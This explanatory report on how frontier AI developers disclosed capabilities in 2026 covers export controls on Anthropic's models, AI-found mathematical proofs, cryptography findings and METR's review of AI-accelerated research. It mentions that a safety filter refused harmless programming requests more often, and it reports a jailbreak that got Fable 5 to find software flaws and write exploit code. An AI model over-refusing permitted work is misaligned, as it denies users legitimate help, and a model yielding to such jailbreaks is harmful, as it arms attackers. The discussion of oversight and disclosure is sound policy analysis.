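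On 9 June Anthropic released its next model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against use for hacking. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to vetted partners. Fortune (2026) noted that the launch came just over a week after Anthropic's confidential filing to sell shares. Anthropic could now earn money from its best model. It told customers that nobody could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards.

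Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick forbidding it to give either model to any foreign national without a licence, including foreigners in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept its older models on sale.

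The government had learned that researchers at Amazon, one of the Glasswing partners, had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak, and that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

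Commerce lifted the controls in two stages. On 26 June it let organisations on an approved list use Mythos 5 again, and the permission covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, and that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on standards for releasing the models. Fable 5 stayed restricted until 30 June, when Commerce withdrew the controls on both models.

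Fable 5 was back on sale on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also refused harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Some of these commitments extended work it was already doing, so they can't all be attributed to the controls.

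### Whether disclosure brought on the controls

The controls applied only to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the models Lutnick named in his letter. The America First Policy Institute cites unspecified reports that a successor to Mythos finished training in late June and faced no controls. If the reports are right, a foreign engineer at Anthropic may have been able to use the newest model but not Fable 5 for a few days. A developer could conclude that the government restricts only the models it hears about.

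The dates make this less damning than it looks. A letter written on 12 June could hardly have named a model still in training, and by 30 June there were no controls left to apply to the successor. The institute also offers no evidence that Anthropic hid the successor from officials. The gap therefore doesn't show that silence protected anyone, though it does show that an order naming particular models goes out of date quickly.

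The controls also did not follow directly from disclosure. Anthropic publicly described Mythos Preview's abilities in April, and more than 50 organisations used it for two months without a licence. Commerce acted three days after a version went on general sale, once it had heard of a way round the safeguards. On these facts, releasing a model carried more risk of government controls than disclosing it. A developer that feared similar controls would have reason to delay selling a model, but less reason to conceal it.

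Disclosure may still have contributed to the government's response. Anthropic tested eight other models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, on the exploit in the Amazon report, and all eight produced the same demonstration. Commerce took no action against any of them. Fable 5 differed from them in the ability behind its safeguards, which Anthropic had spent two months describing as a danger to national security. A developer that had said less might have attracted less suspicion, although the British tests would have revealed much of the same ability. The administration's explanation was that Anthropic had not responded seriously when Amazon raised its concerns. Anthropic has said publicly that it reviewed the reported jailbreaks and found them harmless or minor.

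Officials also did little to help other companies tell these explanations apart. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the government had not published the order. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of export law unprecedented and reported that it worried developers and their customers. S&P Global (2026) reported that in July a senior Commerce official told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and had not needed to. A company that doesn't know what prompted an intervention may avoid anything that could have prompted it, including telling officials too much.

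The US government helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but Anthropic still received the letter. Cooperation does seem to have shortened the shutdown. In his June 26 letter, Lutnick credited the company's engagement with "significant progress". Researchers at Commerce's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong, which they could judge because Anthropic had let them test both the old safeguards and the new ones. There is no comparable company that refused to cooperate, so nobody knows how much longer the controls would have lasted without that help.

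OpenAI is the nearest comparison. It agreed to the voluntary scheme and faced no export controls, though outside tests suggested that its specialised hacking model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was as powerful as Mythos. However, cooperation took up time that OpenAI wanted to spend selling. Axios reports that the government also reviewed an OpenAI model, and that the company called the reviews unsustainable.

For a developer making fast internal progress, the most worrying part of the June order was probably the ban on access by foreign staff. The America First Policy Institute estimates that more than half of the researchers at top AI companies are foreign nationals. If a similar order covered an unreleased model that was speeding up a company's research, most of its researchers could lose the tool that gave the company its lead. The company would lose no immediate sales, but the better the model was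 at research, the more the order would slow the company down. This can lead developers to hide their largest advances.

So far the fear has not silenced Anthropic. By October it was offering security professionals three tiers of access to its top models, including Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic wanted to sell those models, so the offer is little evidence of how it would treat a model it preferred to keep.

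### The undisclosed-models proposals

The America First Policy Institute wants the government to know about internal models whether or not a developer plans to sell them. It is an advocacy group that defends the June controls, so it argues for wider federal access and says little in its paper about what developers or the public might lose. Its central point is sound regardless of its politics. A model becomes useful to its developer, and worth stealing, as soon as it works, which can be well before any release.

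Besides the government's ignorance, the institute worries that a foreign power could steal an undisclosed model and get better hacking tools than American defenders have. It also worries that an employee could misuse one, since staff typically have unrestricted access to the strongest models. Controls on a named product also don't cover its replacement. The paper proposes three policies in response. Under each, a developer would have to come forward when any model, at any stage of development, matched or beat the company's best other model on the government's classified tests.

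| Policy option | What the government would get | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Read the existing voluntary scheme as covering undisclosed models | Access as soon as a model reaches the trigger | A developer that wants secrecy can decline to take part |
| Have the president require access | The same, from every top company | The legal authority is doubtful |
| Set up regular reports, for example monthly | Test scores, computing power used by undisclosed models, security weaknesses | The government depends on the developer's own figures |

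Extending the voluntary scheme would be easiest, because the order already mentions models "under development". But a developer can avoid learning that it has reached the trigger by not asking for the classified test. The incentive not to measure would be strongest at a company that suspected it had reached the trigger.

If the government could compel access to models, companies would lose that choice. SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* quotes Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck as saying that existing national security laws offer no obvious basis for making companies submit models. The June letter showed that officials may act before the legal questions are settled. However, the power to stop a company from exporting a product is different from the power to make it hand over something it has never sold.

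Monthly reports would do the most to reveal an internal capability jump, because a series of scores lets officials see a break from the trend as it happens. Figures for computing power could also show that a developer is moving resources from customers to its own research. The reports would be cheaper than access and easier to protect from theft. The institute leaves open whether they would be compulsory or voluntary.

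All three options would inform only the government. The public would learn of a jump only if officials chose to disclose it, and they might have their own reasons for secrecy. The proposals also put no limit on what officials could do with the information, so a developer that reported a jump would risk having Commerce restrict its model. Clear rules on when the government can intervene would make that risk less of a deterrent to disclosure. Anthropic asked for something similar on the day of the shutdown, when it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law.

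### What the government has done since

The administration relied on voluntary arrangements and did not disclose the details. On 2 July, Stan (2026) reported in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* that the administration was negotiating release standards with developers. The framework was nearly complete by the end of the month, but Hess (2026) wrote in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that it was still unclear what counted as a frontier model and whether it was truly voluntary. In August, an official said the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

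A month later, the White House had still not published the framework, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The large developers had read it, but open-source developers had mostly been left out. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) described a coalition of left and right calling for its release. Large companies that stay close to the government benefit from knowing the rules before smaller competitors do. Because the framework is secret, outsiders also can't check whether it covers internal models.

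On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities, bring in independent auditors and have a committee of each company's board review reports on its controls. Directors and auditors could then learn of an internal capability jump sooner. The agreement had no means of enforcement, and Trump called it "morally binding".

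In October the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models, which would cover internal work that the June order mostly leaves out. DiMolfetta (2026) reported the plan in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* while a federal task force under Jay Clayton was working out the government's relationship with developers. Bills before Congress would make some disclosure mandatory, but Trump still opposed federal legislation as of the end of September.

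## Proofs and milestones announced from unreleased models

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly used mathematical results to show what their unreleased models could do. Hardly anyone wants to restrict a model for being good at mathematics, whereas officials worry about models that are good at hacking. On 1 August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented work by an internal version of Astra, the company's next major model. Nine days later, Anthropic described a new result about the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study prime numbers. An unreleased Claude model had found it during a failed attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the primes are distributed. Much larger results followed in the autumn.

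### Eleven days from training to announcement

GPT-6 Astra went on sale on 3 September. Five days later OpenAI announced that a model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra" had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The model proved that, according to the equations, a three-dimensional fluid that starts out moving smoothly can speed up without limit in a finite time. Mathematicians had not known whether this was possible.

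OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) dates the start of the model's training to 28 August, and training was still under way when the company announced the proof. The public heard of this model 11 days after its training began, whereas it heard of GPT-4 seven months after training ended. In July 2025 an OpenAI researcher, quoted by Willison, wrote that staff at leading developers usually know what the best models can do "months before anyone else". The 11-day figure may overstate how quickly OpenAI disclosed the jump. A model ready to attempt Millennium problems after four days of training was probably built on an earlier one, so some staff may have expected the jump before 28 August.

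OpenAI said it made the announcement because the world should know how fast AI is progressing and what to expect from upcoming models. In doing so, it also told customers that the product it had launched five days earlier was already well behind, which is unlikely to have helped sales.

Competition explains the speed of these announcements at least as well as public spirit does. On 1 September OpenAI heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and it set its new model to work on all the open ones. The rumour was wrong, and came from work by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the pair wanted more time to write up their work, but published just before midnight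 on 7 September because word of it had reached OpenAI. Buckmaster apologised that one of their three papers was "AI slop". OpenAI made its own announcement 12 hours later.

The episode is unusually direct evidence that disclosure can spur rivals. A rumour was enough to make a rival spend several million dollars on computing within a week, according to an estimate OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck gave Quanta Magazine. But the same rivalry also brought both results into the open sooner. Similarly, in July 2025 OpenAI announced its gold-medal score at the international mathematics contest straight after the closing ceremony. Google DeepMind, which had also reached that level, waited until the following Monday, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. Whoever announces a famous result first gets most of the credit. Companies get no comparable credit for being first to speed up their own research,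 so this pressure to disclose is much weaker for that kind of progress, which worries people most.

OpenAI kept using the same model, which by 21 September had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, at a pace that surprised the company's mathematicians. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* describes internal discussions about how to prepare the field for what was coming. On 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts, sorted into 372 groups. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company drew on advice from an independent group at the Institute for Advanced Study and was working to release the model, which outsiders still couldn't use.

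A piece of mathematics that OpenAI published on 6 October helped Levent Alpöge, an employee of its main rival, even though OpenAI had revealed nothing about how it trained its model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, summarises Alpöge's timeline of his next big result, which begins with OpenAI's publication and ends on 16 November with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

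### Why a computer-checked proof is hard to doubt

Alpöge released the proof on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. He had worked with what Mills calls an unreleased "research" version of Claude. The proof ran to about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. It was too long for anyone to read in full, but a computer could check it in hours. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, started checking it that day. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that two independently written checking programs had accepted the full proof by the evening.

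The next day the people who maintain Lean and its library of mathematics certified the proof as correct. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out what they had to establish:

1. The formal statement really expresses the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already vetted that statement, which was in the library before Alpöge's proof.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people reported that it did.
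3. The code proves that exact statement. Two separate tools compared the two and found them identical.
4. The proof is valid. Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

Rubinstein, at the University of Waterloo, reached the same verdict in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) and published the scripts so anyone could repeat the checks. Rubinstein and Sutherland both used Anthropic's Claude Code to run them. Using it doesn't weaken the result, because the verdict comes from the checking programs, which people can run without AI.

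Unravelling requires claims that take no effort to check, and few claims about AI come as close to that as a mathematical proof. Finding a proof can be extremely hard even when checking it is routine. A company can't fake one, and a weak model won't stumble on the answer to a question that mathematicians had failed to solve for more than 150 years. Checking the Riemann proof took about a day, whereas Epoch AI needed nine weeks to judge how far Claude Mythos was ahead of the trend in hacking, and even then part of the answer was unclear.

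It also revealed little about how Anthropic had trained Claude, and even the mathematics was hard to understand. Rubinstein's guide for human readers had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on 13 statements it did not prove. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a much shorter version of about 76,000 lines, which passed the same kinds of checks.

The choice of problem made the announcement stronger evidence of the model's ability. When a company picks its best results after the fact, outsiders can't tell whether the model is strong or the problems merely suited it. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who said it was reasonable to suspect such selection with earlier proofs but not with the Riemann hypothesis, because people had for decades named its proof as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. A week before the announcement,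 users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected a proof in about 2035. Mowshowitz notes that many of these users rarely update their forecasts, so informed people probably expected it sooner, though still well after 2026.

After Lean checks a proof, people must still confirm that the formal statement means what the announcement claims. This was easy for the Riemann hypothesis. However, OpenAI first described its Navier–Stokes result on a press call, before outsiders could see the proof, and The Next Web judged in *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* that the published version narrowed the claim. OpenAI's proof covers the case in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Proving that case counts as a solution to the official problem, but a reader who had heard only that fluids can "blow up" might not have known about the force.

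### What a proof leaves out

A valid proof shows that some combination of people, models and computing power found it at least once, but not how much of each was needed. Outsiders depend on what the developer chooses to disclose about that, and OpenAI disclosed more as the year went on.

| OpenAI's announcement | Computing used | Problems attempted | Human guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten results, 1 August | About $2,000 at the company's prices | At least ten | People prepared the manuscripts with the model |
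| Navier–Stokes, 8 September | Several million dollars | All open Millennium problems and a few others | Staff redirected agents and passed ideas between groups |
| 372 groups of results, 6 October | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result | About 4,000 | One prompt for almost every result |

Readers can learn little from a list of successes without knowing the number of attempts. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. If each group of results answers one of them, the model succeeded about 9% of the time. That rate is remarkable for open research problems, but someone who saw only the 722 manuscripts could easily think the model rarely fails.

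The computing effort behind the proofs is just as informative. About 10,000 copies of the model worked at once on Navier–Stokes and took 88 hours to find the proof. A month later, a single agent with a single prompt was enough for most results, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) quotes Scientific American calling this "a striking difference". The October problems were mostly easier, so the drop in computing effort doesn't measure how much the model improved. Lean also can't confirm what OpenAI spent or how often its model failed.

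Human help is even harder to measure. OpenAI's staff gave the agents different versions of the problem, moved them to Navier–Stokes when it looked promising, and gave them other agents' solution to the related problem about fluids without viscosity. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the best ideas from each group and share them with the others. Both OpenAI and the Alpöge–Buckmaster team relied heavily on a strategy that two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed without AI. In the Riemann case, Alpöge chose the approach and says that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Outsiders cannot tell how far Claude would have got with a less expert partner or on its own.

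A proof also cannot show where its ideas came from. Buckmaster, who had used OpenAI's models in his own research, appeared to suggest that the company or its agents had benefited from that work. OpenAI denied that anyone had seen the work or looked up specific user data, but said it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

The largest omission is the model's ability in other fields. Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at any task with a definite test, including improving AI. That is plausible for tasks such as making code run faster, where a program can measure success in minutes. Much of AI research gives slower and noisier feedback, since an idea that helps a small model may fail in a large one, and testing it there can cost millions of dollars. The proof is therefore good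 evidence that Anthropic had a much stronger model than the public did, but weaker evidence that the model was speeding up Anthropic's research.

### The automated research intern

On 6 September, two days before it announced the Navier–Stokes proof, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. For anyone worried about an intelligence explosion, this news matters more than any theorem because it concerns AI systems that help to build their successors.

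OpenAI's claim that its software has reached the level of an intern is also much harder to check. People disagree about what an intern can do, and no test settles when software has matched one. OpenAI set the goal and decided for itself that it had met it. Outsiders can learn little from the claim without evidence.

More convincing evidence might include records of the experiments the system ran, how often staff had to correct it and how much time it saved on projects. All of this would be useful to competitors. OpenAI published a complete proof of the theorem but little evidence for its claim about the intern, as the economics of disclosure predicts.

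When OpenAI presented the intern, it also raised unresolved safety questions about AI that can help build more powerful AI. On the same day, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Warnings like these can hurt a company by inviting regulation, which makes the underlying claim a little more believable. But they can also advertise the technology's power, so they don't replace evidence.

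### Lattice cryptography and the results that stayed secret

Mathematical results can do harm when they bear on encryption. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography by unreleased Claude models. Lattice cryptography protects data using hard problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. Governments are adopting it because quantum computers, once powerful enough, could break much of the encryption now in use. One paper described a new quantum attack, and the other three supported the security of some lattice systems. The proofs were written in Lean, as were those for the autumn's other results.

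Anthropic gave experts time to review the work before publishing it. The *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, by a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group, is dated November. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reported the reviewers' reassurances on the day of publication. The panel found that the attack did not break ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the two US standards built on lattices. It expected the attack to improve and advised organisations to continue moving to the new standards. On 3 December the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets the standards, said it had assessed the results and remained confident in them. Outside experts quoted in *Anthropic research raises questions about security of post-quantum encryption* (Dille and DiMolfetta, 2026) also saw no threat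 to current systems.

Publishing the papers together with a review probably prevented some panic, because people who hear of a result but can't read it tend to imagine the worst. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that a cryptic link had already caused fears about encryption a few days earlier.

The two companies treated more dangerous findings differently. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) issued a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. Researchers at each company had found them separately in recent months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and don't affect NIST's new standards. The companies told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The NSA had referred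 to the discoveries on 2 December, when it called for a faster move to the new standards. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* that Amazon, Apple and OpenAI were among the companies supporting that call by the next day.

Security concerns therefore delayed disclosure to the public by weeks or months but did not delay disclosure to the government. Because of the same concerns, anyone can check the lattice papers, which have little practical effect, but the findings that alarmed officials remain unpublished. Outsiders therefore can't judge how serious those findings are or how capable a model must be to make them.

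Some indirect evidence supports the claims. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have moved up the replacement of their own encryption, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027. The change is expensive, and a company would be unlikely to make it just to make its models look impressive. The NSA also had its own reasons to examine the claims before repeating them. To prove later exactly what they knew, the companies could publish a cryptographic hash of each finding now, as Anthropic did for the software flaws that Mythos found.

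### Reputation and recruiting

OpenAI spent several million dollars on a math problem with a $1 million prize, which it said it did not intend to claim. It wanted to test its model, but it also received publicity that advertising rarely brings. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* said the day might be the biggest in mathematics for at least two decades, and quoted a mathematician who compared the proof to the computer Deep Blue's victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Anthropic received similar coverage in November, when the Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) brought the Riemann proof to general readers.

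Publicity can also hurt a developer. eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* describes the backlash in October 2025, when OpenAI staff promoted mathematical breakthroughs by GPT-5 and one of its vice-presidents later deleted a post about them. By August 2026 the company was attaching computer-checked proofs to its results, which protects it from that kind of embarrassment but not from disputes over credit. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the Navier–Stokes dispute raised the question of whether scientists can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work. A company that sells those tools to scientists has a lot to lose if they decide it isn't safe.

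There is little evidence that the proofs help with recruiting, and nobody appears to have compared job applications or accepted offers before and after an announcement. The best reason to expect an effect is that researchers want credit for their work. Alpöge asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about announcing the Riemann proof and felt he could not bear to wait any longer. Mathematicians might leave a company that made them keep such results secret. But rapid progress puts some researchers off. On the day OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes proof, Jacob Coxon said he was leaving Anthropic because he did not want to contribute to the race between the two companies.

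## What Anthropic published and redacted about its faster research

OpenAI gave little evidence for its automated research intern. Anthropic, which has also said that AI is speeding up its research, let a team from METR study its internal data on the question for eleven weeks. The study is the closest thing yet to a direct test of whether a developer making unusually fast progress would tell the public. Anthropic let METR publish its conclusion that progress had roughly doubled, but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

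### A promise and the first figures

In May 2026 the Anthropic Institute, which Anthropic set up to study the effects of AI, released a five-page research agenda. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, the agenda committed Anthropic to publishing detailed information about how AI tools had sped up its own work. Jack Clark, the co-founder who heads the institute, said the motive was to "tell the whole story". Axios pointed out that the agenda also helped Anthropic's image as the responsible developer. The promise made it harder for Anthropic to stay silent later, because outsiders now knew what it was supposed to report.

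In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) agreed, but largely because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, and found the report's own case inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a no. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* mentions no specific redactions to comment on, but this is little indication of how much Anthropic withheld, because the February report drew heavily on internal tests and monitoring that it only summarised.

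Anthropic published its first figures in June in *When AI builds itself*, which reports that the company's engineers were adding eight times as much code per day as in earlier years. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because counting lines ignores their quality. Tom's Hardware described another result, from a test of how much each new model can speed up training code. Claude Opus 4 achieved roughly a threefold speedup in May 2025, and the then unreleased Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. Nobody outside the company had audited these numbers, and Anthropic had filed to go public only days before the paper appeared.

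Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applied standard economic models to the code figure and estimated that coding agents alone might have more than doubled a researcher's total output, if the new code was as good as the old. Others at METR disagreed.

On 12 September Dario Amodei called on the industry to improve AI models more slowly. Five days later Anthropic proposed ways to track the pace of improvement, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents' actions and how it divides its computing power. It includes a snapshot of each from inside Anthropic.

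These disclosures are unusually revealing for a developer. A rival that learns how Anthropic divides its computing power can copy that division. Anthropic had a reason to accept this risk, because a coordinated slowdown would need every developer to publish comparable figures, and one of them had to do it first. Anthropic had said in June that it would slow down only if rivals near the frontier verifiably did the same.

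Outsiders soon used Anthropic's automation data to make forecasts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027. But one set of measurements can't show a break in the trend, so the data will help outsiders spot a jump only if Anthropic keeps repeating the measurements.

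### Just under a factor of two

On 14 August, Anthropic published a second risk report, a 186-page document covering February to July. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) summarises the report as finding that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, though not twice as fast. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low but sounded less sure. Anthropic's best tests had stopped being useful because models were scoring too close to the maximum.

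The comparison with a factor of two mattered because of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it has set itself for handling more capable models. The policy defines a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives the two conditions in the version that took effect in July:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
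2. The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating the research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated research among the changes since February. A reader who knew the policy would have taken "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean that Anthropic was still below the threshold.

METR also read a private version of the August report, which was less definite than the public one. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company considered that estimate more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also said it was plausible that its overall acceleration had exceeded a factor of two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and suggested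 that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

The public wording accurately described Anthropic's central estimate. In Grossman's example of the apple seller, buyers assume the worst that a label allows. A reader worried about fast progress who treated Anthropic's statement the same way would have guessed a figure just under two, which was close to the right number. But that reader would also have ruled out anything higher, which Anthropic privately had not. By describing its estimate as below two, the company gave a milder impression than its own analysis did.

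METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Readers waited twelve weeks for METR's correction.

In April, some critics had suspected Anthropic of the opposite fault. The company had said it took seriously an estimate that Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive, and that the estimate matched its own experience. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says that, read strictly, this would mean Anthropic would be just as happy to have no AI but have every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour. The post calls that very unlikely.

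Productivity and the pace of progress are different quantities, so Anthropic may have been candid both times. Still, the claims match its incentives. Reporting high productivity makes a new model look valuable to customers, while a high estimate of progress in a risk report would bring the company closer to a threshold in its own rules.

### What METR saw and concluded

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

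The team saw test scores for unreleased models, measurements from different stages of training and the computing power Anthropic used in each area of training. It also saw headcounts, staff surveys, Anthropic's own analyses of the speed-up and forecasts of how a future model would perform. Brinsa singles out the dates when models became available to most employees. With those dates, METR could place models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the ones it sold.

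METR did not try the unreleased models or ask to. Anthropic could also turn down individual requests for information. METR therefore checked Anthropic's interpretation of its records more thoroughly than the records themselves.

METR published its findings on 5 November. Most of the team believed Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Some of the evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number.

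| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |
| Trend in Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same trend under other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Trend with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times its old rate, so it made about as much progress in one year as it previously had in two. The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR's choice of method matters more, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

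Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less finely tuned to the tests than other companies' are. If the scores from before late 2025 understate how fast Anthropic was progressing, part of the apparent doubling comes from an inaccurate baseline.

Mowshowitz explains that someone who looked only at public models could see a single step up at Mythos, with progress otherwise continuing at the old rate. When Anthropic's private scores for its unreleased models are added, a lasting increase in the rate fits better. The two interpretations have very different implications for the following year, and outsiders needed those scores to tell them apart.

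Anthropic had already disclosed part of this. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the safety document for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks earlier, and about 1.7 times in one for a Haiku model. He was surprised that METR's result surprised so many people, since staff at the leading companies had been warning about fast progress. But METR had no product to sell, so people who had discounted Anthropic's warnings had less reason to discount the same conclusion from METR.

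### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, although Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more of their ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

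AI has to make researchers much more than twice as fast to double the pace of progress. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on the efficiency of the training methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four while computing power still contributes one, better methods must contribute three, so they have to improve three times as fast. If computing power used to contribute only half as much as better methods, the methods have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

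Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes it matters as much as their labour, so the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour. Doubling the rate takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research speeds up, which brings Cotra's very uncertain estimate to about ten times the labour. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. The two figures roughly agree, though METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

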